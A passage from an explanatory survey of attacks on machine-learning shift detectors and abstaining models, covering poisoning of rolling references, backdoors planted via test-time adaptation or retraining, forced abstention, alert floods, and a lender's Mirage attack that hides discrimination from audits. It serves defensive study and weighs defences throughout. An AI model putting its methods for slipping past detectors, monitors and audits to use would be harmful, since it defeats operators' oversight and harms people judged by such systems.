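| 16 | Falls 1 mm a second | Overflow | 3 | Failed |
| 31 | Jumps below the low mark | Overflow | 11 | 39 |
| 32 | Jumps above the danger mark | Empty the tank | 1 | 5 |
| 33 | Jumps above the high mark | Empty the tank | 2 | 19 |
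| 36 | Jumps below the danger mark | Overflow | 1 | 32 |

Attacks 3 and 16 changed the reading gradually. At the looser threshold of 0.2, they needed only one or two planted sequences, whatever the sequence length, because a gradual change was already close to what the detector classed as normal. The more elaborate method did worse on this data, succeeding in six of the seven attacks with sequences of 2 readings and in four with sequences of 30.

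*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier study of the same plant, found a way to poison the detector for only four of ten attacks, and concluded that detectors of this kind "cannot easily be manipulated". For attack 31, neither of its methods worked at a threshold of 0.1, while the simpler method in the 2021 paper succeeded at every sequence length. The two studies chose different sets of attacks, so their overall success rates are not directly comparable. But the results for attack 31 show that failure with one method is weak evidence that a detector is safe.

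Neither result proves that the attack would work in a running plant. Kravchik and colleagues did not know the true water levels during the recorded attacks, so they imitated the attacks on normal data. Their detector also modelled only a few related sensors at a time, and their methods were too slow to calculate planted readings in real time.

They tested three ways to make poisoning harder. A lower threshold limits the size of each poisoning step, and on this data the operator could lower it from 0.2 to 0.05 without any false alarms. Longer sequences also help and reduce accuracy only slightly. The F1 score for detecting all the recorded attacks fell from 0.846 with single readings to 0.828 with sequences of 30.

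The third defence is to run two detectors, one with short sequences and one with long ones, and raise an alarm if either detects a problem. On the artificial signals, an attacker needed 8 planted sequences to achieve a change of 0.5 against the short detector alone, 5 against the long one and 62 against both together. The original training set was equivalent to 10 such sequences, so the attacker had to plant more than six times as much data as the operator started with. The attack still worked, and the test used only the simpler of the two methods.

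### Frozen and rolling references

An operator could prevent this kind of poisoning by never updating the reference data. The attacker then can't move the reference, so every step away from normal adds to the measured difference. A detector with a rolling reference responds to how fast the data change rather than how far they have moved.

The KS test from the first section has 100 scores on each side and an alarm threshold of 0.192. Suppose an attacker replaces another 5 per cent of the traffic in each new window with inputs whose scores are completely unlike normal ones. If the detector compares each window with the one before it, the gap stays at about 0.05, apart from sampling noise, and after 20 windows, or 2,000 inputs, the attacker's data have replaced all the normal data. If the detector instead compares each window with a frozen reference, the gap reaches 0.20 in the fourth window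 and sets off the alarm.

But a frozen reference goes out of date. Kravchik and colleagues cite a study of two datasets collected from the same water plant at different times. The normal data had drifted so much between them that a detector trained on the older set was useless on the newer one. In the CUSUM example, a detector sensitive enough to catch a drift of 0.033 would raise alarms just as often if a slowly ageing pump caused the drift. The operator would have to investigate all of these alarms, or else raise the threshold or update the reference, both of which give an attacker more room.

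Retraining on a mix of old and new data slows an attacker down but also slows the detector's adjustment to real changes, and the SWaT experiments show that the protection is limited. Each time the detector in those experiments retrained, it used part of the original training data along with the planted readings. When Kravchik and colleagues tried a random selection of old and new data instead, the attacker needed more planted sequences, but the overall findings were the same.

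An operator can also keep the first reference and compare every proposed update with it. This would show how far the reference had moved in total, even if each step had been too small to notice, but someone would still need to check whether an attacker or an ageing pump had moved it.

### Models that update themselves on incoming data

Some models go beyond a rolling reference and adjust their own settings to each batch of inputs. This is called test-time adaptation, and it helps a model cope with dataset shift when no correct answers are available. It also lets one user's inputs affect the answers another user gets.

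Many of these methods rely on batch normalisation, which rescales a number $v$ inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch:

$$z = \frac{v - \text{batch average}}{\text{batch standard deviation}} .$$

Suppose a victim's image produces a value of 2 in a batch with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The network then passes on a value of 1. If an attacker's images raise the batch average to 3 without changing the standard deviation, the network passes on −1 for the same victim image.

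Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, used this to plant a hidden rule in a model while it was running. Their attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small patch that could be stuck on an object in front of a camera. The attacker wants the model to give any image with the trigger a chosen label and to treat all other images much as it would without the attack. To do this, the attacker sends altered images to a shared service, where they must be processed in the same batch as the victims' images. The attacker knows the original model but not the adaptation method, the model's later settings or other users' inputs.

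To prepare the attack, Nguyen and Nguyen repeatedly divided their own images into ordinary images, altered images and stand-ins for victims. They adjusted the alterations so that images with the trigger would get the target label while predictions for ordinary images stayed the same. These two goals conflicted in 99.9 per cent of the steps. Adding them together produced an inconspicuous attack that worked only 38 per cent of the time, so the researchers gave priority to the target label and allowed only limited movement towards the second goal.

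Because the operator has no correct answers to check, the researchers measured stealth by changes in the model's output. Entropy distribution drift (EDD) measures how much the distribution of the model's uncertainty changes on non-target images. A second measure tracks whether the model's answers stay consistent when an image is slightly altered. The researchers also compared how often each label appeared with and without the attack.

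The table gives the range of success rates, in per cent, across five adaptation methods and two triggers, with the average EDD in brackets. A lower EDD means the attack is less noticeable. The datasets are standard image collections with artificial defects added. FCA and RTTDP are earlier attacks that Nguyen and Nguyen adapted to use a trigger.

| Dataset | New attack | FCA, adapted | RTTDP, adapted |
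|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 79–96 (0.23) | 50–63 (0.60) | 23–61 (0.16) |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67–93 (0.16) | 44–81 (0.62) | 30–78 (0.10) |
| ImageNet-C | 88–97 (0.24) | 72–96 (0.60) | 21–54 (0.15) |

Without an attack, the model gave the target label to less than 4 per cent of images with the trigger. The new attack was the most successful throughout, but RTTDP was harder to notice by this measure.

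The evidence that the attack is stealthy is weaker than the evidence that it succeeds. An otherwise similar attack not designed for stealth had an EDD of 0.245, against 0.225 for the full method, and did about equally well on the second measure. The clearest benefit was a smaller change in label frequencies. On CIFAR-10-C, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the frequencies with and without the attack was 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for attacks such as FCA, which produced a visible surplus of the target label.

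The CUSUM formulas give a rough estimate of how long an operator would take to detect the attack. If a detector watched the predicted labels, knew the label frequencies with and without the attack, and raised a false alarm once every 10,000 predictions, it would need about 530 predictions to detect the attack at a divergence of 0.006 and about 160 at 0.03. If one image in twenty carried the trigger, about 27 triggered images would arrive before the alarm in the first case, and most of them would get the wrong label. A real operator would probably need longer, because they wouldn't know during the attack what the label frequencies would be without it. Nguyen and Nguyen's results show how little the attack changed the output, but not how long it would go unnoticed, because they did not test a detector with an alarm threshold.

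They tested three kinds of defence. One, already used in some adaptation methods, ignores inputs on which the model is very uncertain, but the model was more certain about the attacker's images than about ordinary ones, so the filter let them through. Another replaces the batch average with the median, which extreme values affect less, but the attack still succeeded about 80 per cent of the time.

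The most effective defence averaged the model's settings over many updates, so that no single batch could change them much. This reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C to about 13 per cent. But the rate rose to about 41 per cent when the attacker also blurred, cropped or flipped the altered images, because their effects then built up from one update to the next. Nguyen and Nguyen had not designed the attack to counter the averaging, so an attacker who did might do better.

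## What can an attacker gain by setting off alarms on purpose?

Even a false alarm harms the operator. The service may switch to a less effective fallback, reviewers may waste time on harmless cases, or the model may retrain on the attacker's data. Causing an alarm is easier than trying to avoid detection, because the attacker's inputs only have to look strange.

An attacker doesn't need many inputs to set off an alarm. In the earlier KS example, with 100 scores on each side, 20 inputs that score higher than any normal one set off the alarm at the 5 per cent setting, and 28 do so at the 0.1 per cent setting, provided the rest of the window matches the reference. CUSUM can be even easier to set off. If the operator tunes it for a drift of one standard deviation and sets the threshold at 8.52, a single reading 9.1 standard deviations above normal is enough. The operator can prevent this by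 capping how much any one reading adds to the sum.

A flag on a single input mostly affects the person who sent it, while a batch alarm can affect every user. If 20 strange inputs in a window of 100 make the operator move the whole service to a fallback, the 80 ordinary inputs go there too. The operator could limit the detector to counting five inputs per account in each window, but an attacker could still reach 20 with four accounts.

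### Forcing a model to abstain

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies models that abstain unless a certifier can prove that no small change to the input would alter the answer. A certifier is not a shift detector, but a failed proof sends the input to a fallback, just as a flag would.

For each class, the certifier works out the lowest and highest scores the network could give after any permitted change. It approves the predicted class $c$ only if

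$$\underline{o}_c > \overline{o}_i \quad \text{for every other class } i,$$

where $\underline{o}_c$ is the lowest possible score for $c$ and $\overline{o}_i$ the highest possible score for class $i$. Suppose the score for "stop sign" could range from 4 to 6 and no other class could exceed 3. The certifier approves the answer. If the score for "stop sign" could fall to 2, the model has to abstain, even though "stop sign" is still its best guess.

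An attacker can make a sound certifier's proof fail, but can't make it prove something false. Lorenz and colleagues did this with a backdoor triggered by a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner of the image. In the direct attack, the attacker trains the model, perhaps as a supplier, and adds a training goal that makes the score ranges of different classes overlap whenever the square is present. In the indirect attack, the attacker can only add images to the victim's training set. These images, equal to 1 per cent of the original set, carry the square and random labels. The model can't learn a consistent answer for them, so its scores for different classes end up too close together to certify.

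The table shows the percentage of test images that the certifier approved after the indirect attack. The digits are from MNIST, and the signs are from GTSRB, which contains photos of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The permitted change was about five brightness steps for digits and one for signs.

| How the victim trained the model | Digits, no trigger | Digits, trigger | Signs, no trigger | Signs, trigger |
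|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.6 | 15.6 | 38.4 | 13.1 |
| Training on altered images | 91.5 | 15.7 | 56.4 | 17.5 |
| Training for certification | 97.2 | 33.8 | 82.2 | 40.8 |

The backdoor was hard to notice on digit images without the trigger. The certifier approved at most one percentage point fewer of these images than it did with a clean model. On sign images the drop was as large as 8 points, but an operator would need to compare against a clean model to notice it.

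Some of the paper's figures conflict. A second test of ordinary training on digits with the same settings gives 3.5 per cent with the trigger instead of 15.6. The abstract also attributes a 95-point fall to poisoning 1 per cent of the data, but the detailed results show a fall that large only for a version of the direct attack. In that version, the model still classified 98.6 per cent of the triggered digits correctly, but the certifier approved none of them at the largest permitted change, so nearly all the answers the system would have discarded were correct.

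Under the indirect attack, models trained for certification classified only 8.8 per cent of triggered digits correctly on average, slightly worse than guessing. The training seemed to resist the attack when the permitted change was largest, because the certifier still approved 93.6 per cent of triggered digits. The operator would probably have received certified wrong answers, which is worse than abstention.

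### Weak fallbacks and scarce ones

The damage from forced abstention depends on the fallback. If the model abstains on a share $a$ of inputs, Lorenz and colleagues give the system's average usefulness $u$ and its average cost per input $c$ as

$$u = (1-a)\,u_{\text{model}} + a\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad c = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}} .$$

With ordinary training on digits, a model abstained on 13.4 per cent of images without the trigger and 84.4 per cent with it. If the model were right on 98 per cent of the images it answered, and a simpler rule that was right 80 per cent of the time handled the rest, the trigger would lower the system's accuracy from 95.6 to 82.8 per cent.

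Suppose the fallback is a person who needs ten seconds for each case, and 1,000 inputs arrive every hour. Accuracy may not fall, but the reviewing work rises from 22 minutes per hour to 2 hours and 21 minutes. The operator needs three reviewers instead of one, or a backlog builds up and the service becomes unavailable. These figures assume every input carries the trigger. If only a tenth do, the work rises to 34 minutes, and one reviewer is still enough.

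The attacker therefore gains most by getting the trigger onto other people's inputs. Lorenz and colleagues suggest a sticker on a road sign that would make every passing car with the backdoored model hand control back to its driver. They also describe an attacker who hides a trigger in a software library that many apps use, forcing an app store to review all those apps by hand. They did not test either scenario in practice.

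Without a backdoor, an attacker can still alter an ordinary image so that it looks unfamiliar to the detector, as Chen and colleagues did in the experiments described earlier. The attacker must control each input, so this method is better suited to wasting reviewers' time than to denying service to other users.

Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against backdoors. The first removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data. Removing three-quarters of the neurons in one layer raised the approval rate for triggered digits from 15.6 to 38.0 per cent, still far below the 90.8 per cent for clean ones. The other two try to detect backdoors by searching for a trigger that pushes inputs towards one particular label. Neither found this backdoor, whose trigger doesn't favour any label.

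Their practical advice is to build a fallback that can handle the full load, because an attacker can send it far more than the occasional hard case. They also call for guarantees on how often anyone can force a system to abstain. (The operator can also engineer abstention, which the next section covers.)

### Filling the review queue

An attacker can also use false alarms to distract reviewers from a real attack. *RADAMS* (2021) calls this informational denial-of-service and proposes a strategy for managing alerts and attention.

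Suppose a malware detector flags 200 files a day and analysts can inspect 80. Of the 200, 20 are malware that the classifier has missed, spread evenly among the 80 most drifted files. An attacker then uploads harmless decoys from one account, all more drifted than the malware. The table shows how many of the 20 malicious files the analysts find on average, depending on how they choose what to inspect. The numbers are invented.

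| How analysts choose | No decoys | 80 decoys | 600 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most drifted first | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| At random | 8 | 5.7 | 2 |
| Half most drifted, half at random | 12.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Most drifted first, at most four per account | 20 | 19 | 19 |

Inspecting the most drifted files first works best when there is no attack, but eighty decoys are enough to hide all the malware, leaving the analysts with only odd, harmless files. Choosing half of the inspected files at random gives the analysts a chance of finding some malware during an attack, though with 600 decoys they would still find none about a third of the time. When there is no attack, this reduces detections by more than a third.

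The per-account limit does much better here because the attacker has only one account. With 20 accounts, the attacker could fill every place again. The limit also works only if the operator knows who sent each file, which may not be the case for samples from a shared intelligence platform.

### Evidence from alert floods

The best-documented attacks of this kind targeted intrusion detectors that look for known attack patterns, or signatures, in network traffic. In March 2001 the FBI warned about Stick, a program that automatically triggered floods of alerts. Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain that Stick and a similar tool, Snot, read the signatures of Snort, a free intrusion detector, and sent packets that matched them. A flood can fill the detector's storage, trigger alerts faster than the detector can send them, or overwhelm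 the analyst with false alerts.

Snort's developers responded by making it ignore packets that weren't part of an established connection. An attacker then had to send at least three packets per alert and find a computer on the network that would answer. Some floods were still possible, because some real attacks need only one packet and no connection, and Snort still had to raise alerts for those.

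Tedesco and Aickelin tested a rate limit on alerts. Each kind of alert has its own supply of tokens, which refills at two per second and holds at most 20. Each alert uses one token, and if none is left, the system only counts the alert. The separate supplies stop a flood of one kind of alert from crowding out the others. Tedesco and Aickelin also tracked the steps of known attack strategies so that the limit would not hide a whole step from the analyst.

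One test replayed a flood of about 7,343 packets a second, recorded at a hacking contest. The limit cut logged alerts from 300,741 to 696 and the running time from 18.5 to 12.8 seconds. This is good evidence that a limit can keep the software running.

The method helps the analyst less, because each token supply could still let through 7,220 alerts in an hour, far more than anyone could read. It also treats all alerts with the same supply as identical, so a real intrusion of the same kind as the flood might only raise the counter by one. Tedesco and Aickelin did not test an attacker who knew this and chose the flood to match the intrusion.

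Researchers have less direct evidence on how floods of alarms affect people. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which offers a platform for experiments on security analysts, reports that false alarms often make up more than 95 per cent of an intrusion detector's alerts. It cites research showing that people perform worse when false alarms are common and real events rare, but adds that few quantitative experiments have measured this in security work. An operator could test this with the method in *SAIBERSOC* (2020), which injects artificial attacks into a security operations centre and compares how accurately analysts report them under different settings. Adding decoys to some runs would show how many it takes before analysts start to miss real attacks.

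False alarms can also lead the operator to weaken the detector. If an attacker causes so many that the operator moves from the 5 per cent setting to the 0.1 per cent setting, the attacker can then swap 27 inputs in 100 without raising an alarm, up from 19. The operator may not suspect an attack, because ordinary mixed traffic can also cause a surge of false alarms.

### Retraining on a false change

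An alarm that starts automatic retraining gives the attacker a chance to change the model itself. *Hybrid MLOps framework for automated lifecycle management of adaptive phishing detection models* describes an experiment in which a phishing detector was sent a stream of web addresses disguised in new ways. Within 18 seconds the population stability index (PSI) reached 0.28, above the alarm threshold of 0.2. The system then retrained on recent data, including the disguised addresses, and deployed the new model in 27 seconds.

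Retraining was the right response in that experiment, but an attacker could trigger it when it isn't needed. PSI sorts values into bins and adds up $(q-p)\ln(q/p)$, where $p$ is a bin's normal share and $q$ its current share. With ten equal bins, an attacker who supplies 19 per cent of the traffic and puts all of it into one bin raises the PSI to about 0.21.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, which Korycki and Krawczyk released in 2020 and published in a journal in 2023, describes three kinds of harm:

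- false adaptation, in which injected data make a model adapt to a change that never happened;
- blocked adaptation, in which injected data contradict a real change and the model fails to learn it;
- wasted labels, in which experts spend their limited time labelling the attacker's inputs because they look new.

Many drift detectors work in two stages, which makes false adaptation easier. At a first warning, the system starts saving inputs and training a new classifier on them. If an alarm follows, the new classifier replaces the current one. The new classifier has therefore been trained on the same inputs that set off the alarm.

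To block adaptation, the attacker needs a real change in the data. Suppose fraudsters switch to small payments at night, and 100 of these payments, correctly labelled as fraud, reach the retraining data. If the attacker adds 100 similar payments labelled "harmless", the model learns that such payments are equally likely to be fraudulent or harmless.

Korycki and Krawczyk also distinguish two ways of injecting data. An attacker can corrupt single inputs, which look like noise. These are unlikely to cause a false alarm, but they can disrupt adaptation to a real change. An attacker can also inject a group of inputs that form a coherent pattern. This requires more knowledge of the data, but it can cause a false alarm and is much harder to dismiss as noise.

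### Testing a robust drift detector

Korycki and Krawczyk tested both methods on 12 data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million inputs, including records of network intrusions and attacks on connected devices. For the first, they randomly mislabelled 5 to 25 per cent of the inputs. For the second, they injected 10 to 100 artificial patterns of 250 inputs each. They compared five existing drift detectors with a new one, all with the same kind of classifier.

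The injected patterns did more damage than wrong labels, with far less data. Even 100 patterns make up only 25,000 inputs, or 2.5 per cent of the shortest streams, but they made the classifiers that relied on existing detectors do worse than guessing. When a quarter of the inputs had wrong labels, many of these classifiers came close to guessing.

The new detector uses a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the inputs and their labels. For an input with features $x_i$ and label indicators $y_k$ (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), the error is

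$$R = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)^2 + \sum_k (y_k - \tilde{y}_k)^2},$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{y}_k$ are the reconstructed values. The detector averages this error over small batches and follows its trend. It raises an alarm when the trend in one batch no longer helps to predict the trend in the next.

Two additions protect the network while it learns. The first limits how far extreme inputs can move the network's settings, and it helped more against wrong labels. The second models noise and switches off features that seem corrupted, and it helped more against injected patterns. Using both worked best on every stream.

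On the network intrusion data, the new detector scored 0.83 under wrong labels, compared with 0.60 to 0.69 for the existing ones. Under injected patterns it scored 0.76, compared with 0.35 to 0.47. These scores are hard to interpret because the measure is by definition the share of performance lost, yet Korycki and Krawczyk treat the highest score as the best. Their printed formula also can't produce a score above 0.2 with five levels of attack. The scores may show the share of performance kept, but it is safer to use them only to rank the detectors.

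The ranking covers only attackers who don't know about the new detector, since Korycki and Krawczyk did not design any attack tailored to it. They also assume that an attacker's data usually make up a small part of the stream and appear intermittently, while a real change persists. An attacker who kept up the same pattern for months would violate that assumption.

Their tests do not show whether the new detector prevents the third kind of harm, wasted labels. The detector still did best when only 5 to 30 per cent of the inputs had labels, but the experimenters chose those inputs at random. An attacker wastes labels by exploiting a system that picks the strangest inputs for labelling, so these tests gave an attacker no opportunity to do it.

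### Creating a false normal state with sound

Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, carried out a forced retraining attack on a physical device, a monitor that learns the normal vibrations of a machine (here, a cooling fan). Because a machine can have several normal modes, the monitor trains an extra model whenever it detects drift during its training phase. After training, it accepts any vibration that fits one of its models.

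The attackers aimed a loudspeaker at the monitor's vibration sensor while the fan was running normally. A tone of about 2,807 hertz made the sensor report a slow vibration like that of a fan with a weight stuck to one blade. The drift measure passed its threshold, so the monitor trained a new model on the false readings. When the experimenters later ran a fan that did have a weight on its blade, the monitor reported no fault, although it had detected the fault without the attack.

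This shows every step from a false change to a missed fault, but only for one fan and one kind of fault. The attacker also had to be near the sensor during the training phase and know what the fault would look like. Ino and colleagues assumed that nobody checked the readings or the training, and did not test a defence. An obvious defence is to ask the machine's user to confirm each new normal mode, since the user would know the fan had been running in only one.

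### Backdoors that arrive as drift

Human checks are less useful against the clean-label backdoors described earlier, because the planted data are harmless and correctly labelled. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* that a drift detector may select samples with a hidden trigger because they look new, and pass them on for retraining.

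They proposed a check that an operator could run before retraining. It replaces some of a sample's most important features with values from other samples, repeats this many times, and measures how far the model's average malware score moves:

$$\text{change} = 100 \times \left\lvert \frac{\bar{s}_m - \bar{s}_0}{\bar{s}_0} \right\rvert .$$

$\bar{s}_0$ is the score of the original sample, and $\bar{s}_m$ is the average score after replacing $m$ features. If the model classifies a sample as harmless only because of a trigger, damaging the trigger should change the score a lot.

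In one test on network traffic, the experimenters left Gmail out of the training data so that it would act as drift. With 100 features replaced, the score changed by about 225 per cent for samples with the trigger, 150 per cent for Gmail and 25 to 75 per cent for familiar harmless traffic. These are averages over 50 samples, so a threshold that catches most samples with the trigger could also exclude some genuine new traffic. On Android apps, the score again changed most for samples with the trigger, followed by drifting samples.

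Tools built for only one of the two problems did badly. CADE could not reliably separate Android apps with the trigger from drifting ones. DUBIOUS, an earlier backdoor detector, had an error rate of 32 per cent on the network traffic and 72 per cent when the researchers tested it on Gmail as an example of drift.

The check needs a model that already contains the backdoor, because a clean model doesn't react to the trigger. Yudin and colleagues call this the worst case for the defender, but it means their results do not show whether the check would stop the first planted samples. They did not run the retraining, and for network traffic they kept only models on which the attack worked more than 75 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew about the check might spread the trigger over more features, so that replacing some of them would have less effect.

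### Checking and undoing an update

A simpler safeguard is to compare the new model with the old one before using it. *ExLightNet*, a paper on detecting intrusions in networks of small devices, proposes retraining on a mix of stored and new traffic, then deploying the new model only if it does better on validation data. The paper's experiments don't include drift or attackers, so they don't test this safeguard.

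Such a comparison should catch a model that has adapted to nonsense, if the validation data are trustworthy. Old data are easier to trust, but after a real change a good new model may do worse on them than the outdated one. Recent data avoid this problem but may include the attacker's inputs, so someone has to check at least a sample of the data by hand.

A backdoor can pass the comparison even on perfect data, because it has no effect on inputs without the trigger. The poisoned network models that Yudin and colleagues used were 97 to 99.5 per cent accurate on clean traffic.

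The operator can also limit how many files each source contributes to retraining, but the limit has to be low. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues described earlier, 100 planted files were enough for a backdoor that usually fooled the classifier, though the original training set held more than 22,000. With a limit of ten files per account, an attacker would need ten accounts to plant that many. Korycki and Krawczyk, Ino and colleagues, and Yudin and colleagues tested neither such limits nor undoing an update.

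To undo an update, the operator needs the previous model, its reference data and a record of which inputs went into each version. Restoring the old model stops the immediate harm, but the next retraining can bring the backdoor back if the attacker's files stay in the training set.

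## Can the operator of a model misuse its warnings?

The operator of a model can also produce false warnings, which harm the people the model judges. Suppose a woman applies for a loan. The lender's model predicts whether she will repay, and abstains if it isn't confident enough. The lender tells her that the model is uncertain about her case and sends her to a slow review with extra paperwork, and she gives up. Regulators see no refusal, so the lender is less likely to be charged with discrimination.

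This example is hypothetical, but *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a lender could build such a model, using an attack called Mirage. Outsiders who force a model to abstain have to alter inputs or poison data, while the lender only has to retrain its own model.

### How Mirage lowers confidence

The lender starts with an ordinary model and chooses a group of applicants, either by a rule (such as age and credit score) or by collecting examples. It then trains the model further. Training continues as usual for everyone outside the group. For people in the group, it pushes the model's probabilities towards a target:

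$$t(\ell) = \begin{cases} \varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{if } \ell \text{ is the correct answer,} \\ \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is the number of possible answers and $\varepsilon$ is a small bonus for the correct one. With two answers and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the correct answer gets 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. An applicant whose probability of repaying was 0.95 now gets about 0.60. If the lender abstains below 0.7, she gets no decision. But "will repay" is still the model's best guess, so a test of accuracy finds nothing wrong.

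Rabanser and colleagues tried this on artificial data and four real datasets. The table shows the accuracy within the targeted group, in per cent.

| Dataset and task | Targeted group | Share of data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: will a loan be repaid? | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2.2 | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| Adult: is income above $50,000? | Married, in a professional specialty job | 8.4 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
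| UTKFace: which age group? | White men | 22.9 | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| CIFAR-100: which kind of object? | Willows, among trees | 1.0 | 92.0 | 92.2 |

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on every dataset, but this requires the bonus. Without it ($\varepsilon = 0$), the target is an even split, and accuracy in the Credit group fell to 51 per cent, a drop that an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

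Rabanser and colleagues also proved that adding neurons to a network can shift its scores in a chosen region while leaving all other outputs unchanged. Fine control would take many neurons in practice, so they used retraining instead. A network with these added neurons still computes its answers correctly, so checking that the lender ran its model properly is not a sufficient defence.

### Confidence that is too low

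A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 60 per cent of the predictions it makes with 60 per cent confidence should be correct. Mirage breaks this match, because the model's accuracy on the targeted group is far higher than its confidence.

In an invented example, a calibrated model judges 1,000 applicants. It is 95 per cent confident about 960 of them and 60 per cent confident about the other 40. The lender then uses Mirage on 20 of the 960, 19 of whom the model judges correctly.

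| Confidence after Mirage | Applicants | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 940 | 893 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 43 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. In the example the ECE is only 0.007, because the miscalibrated bin holds 6 per cent of the applicants. An auditor has to look at each bin separately to find the problem.

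The experiments show the same thing.

| Dataset | ECE before | ECE after | Gap in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Adult | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 |
| UTKFace | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 to 0.03, since no real model is perfectly calibrated. With a limit of 0.03, the manipulated Credit and Adult models would both pass an audit that checked only ECE.

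In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the ECE rose by 0.116, which is more than willows alone can explain. They make up 1 per cent of the images, and changing the confidence of 1 per cent of predictions can move the ECE by at most 0.02. Unless the published figures contain an error, the retraining must also have changed the model's confidence on many other images. If so, the attack may have been easier to detect than a more precise one.

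A lender can make Mirage harder to detect by lowering the model's confidence less. On Credit, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the gap in the targeted bin from 0.114 to 0.042. But at $\varepsilon = 0.8$ the target confidence is 0.9, which many other applicants also get, so the lender can no longer turn away the targeted group without turning away many others.

### Checking a model without seeing it

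A lender may refuse to hand over its model, which is a trade secret, and an auditor can't assume that the confidence scores the lender reports are accurate. A zero-knowledge proof solves both problems because it lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The proofs in Confidential Guardian rely on fixing hidden numbers so that nobody can change them later. Suppose the lender holds the number 7 and the auditor holds two secret keys, 20 and 9. A preliminary exchange gives the lender a tag, $20 + 9 \times 7 = 83$, without revealing the keys to the lender or the 7 to the auditor. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101. If the lender later claims the number was 8, it needs the tag 92, which it has about a 1 in 100 chance of guessing without the keys. Real systems use much larger numbers, so a correct guess is extremely unlikely.

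The two parties can also add hidden numbers. Suppose the lender holds a second number, 5, and the auditor's first key for it is 30, so the tag is $30 + 9 \times 5 = 75$. The lender reveals only the sum of the two numbers, 12, and the sum of their tags, 158, which leaves a remainder of 57 when divided by 101. The auditor adds its two first keys to get 50, computes $50 + 9 \times 12 = 158$, finds the same remainder, and accepts the sum without learning either number. Other operations work on the same principle but require the two parties to exchange more messages.

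Confidential Guardian uses such proofs in four steps:

1. The auditor supplies reference data with known correct answers, and sets the number of bins and the largest permitted gap. The lender commits to one model, which fixes its hidden settings.
2. For each reference case, the lender proves that the probabilities came from the committed model.
3. The lender proves which bin each case belongs to and adds it to three hidden totals for that bin: the number of cases, the sum of their confidence scores and the number of correct predictions.
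4. The lender proves whether every bin's gap is within the limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The lender could still pass the audit with one model and serve customers with another. The usual remedy, described in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), is for the lender to publish its commitment and prove to each customer that the answer came from the audited model. The paper also warns that a certificate earned on audit data known beforehand may not hold on fresh data, so the auditor should use data independent of the model and its training data.

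### The cost, and the need for the right data

The proofs are practical for small models. On a laptop, each reference case took 0.42 seconds for Credit and 0.73 seconds for Adult. At that rate, the 9,000 Credit cases in the experiments would take about one hour and require the two parties to exchange roughly 25 gigabytes, while the 9,769 Adult cases would take about two hours and roughly 47 gigabytes. For the UTKFace image model, the estimate is 333 seconds per case, or 18 days and 6 terabytes for all 4,741 cases. An auditor could spread the work over more machines or use fewer cases, but fewer cases make small groups harder to check.

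Other checks may require less computation from banks. *ZK-SR117* (2026) used 32 zero-knowledge proofs, which took under 4 seconds each, to measure the difference in approval rates between groups on 32,768 real mortgage applications. It also proposes a calibration check but doesn't implement it.

Detection requires reference data that include enough people from the targeted group. If the auditor's data in the invented example included only 4 of the 20, and the model judged all 4 correctly, the gap would fall from 0.12 to 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues removed growing shares of the targeted group from their reference data, and detection became less reliable on every dataset. Some underconfidence remained even after they removed the whole group, probably because the retraining also affected similar cases outside it.

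A strict limit on the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin can fail even a perfectly calibrated model. In a bin of 60 people with 60 per cent confidence, such a model's accuracy typically varies by about 0.06 by chance, so a limit of 0.03 would fail it about two times in three. The auditor needs either a looser limit, which gives the lender more room for misuse, or much more data.

### Auditing the reasons for a decision

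A detector of unusual inputs can also help a model behave differently under audit. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes how an auditor can discover this and still obtain the decisions the model makes in normal use. The auditor sees only the model's final decisions and uses LIME or SHAP, which make many altered copies of a case and estimate from the model's decisions on them how much each feature matters.

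The auditor first collects realistic cases and records the model's decisions on them. Each new query then gets a score based on its 15 nearest realistic cases:

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}},$$

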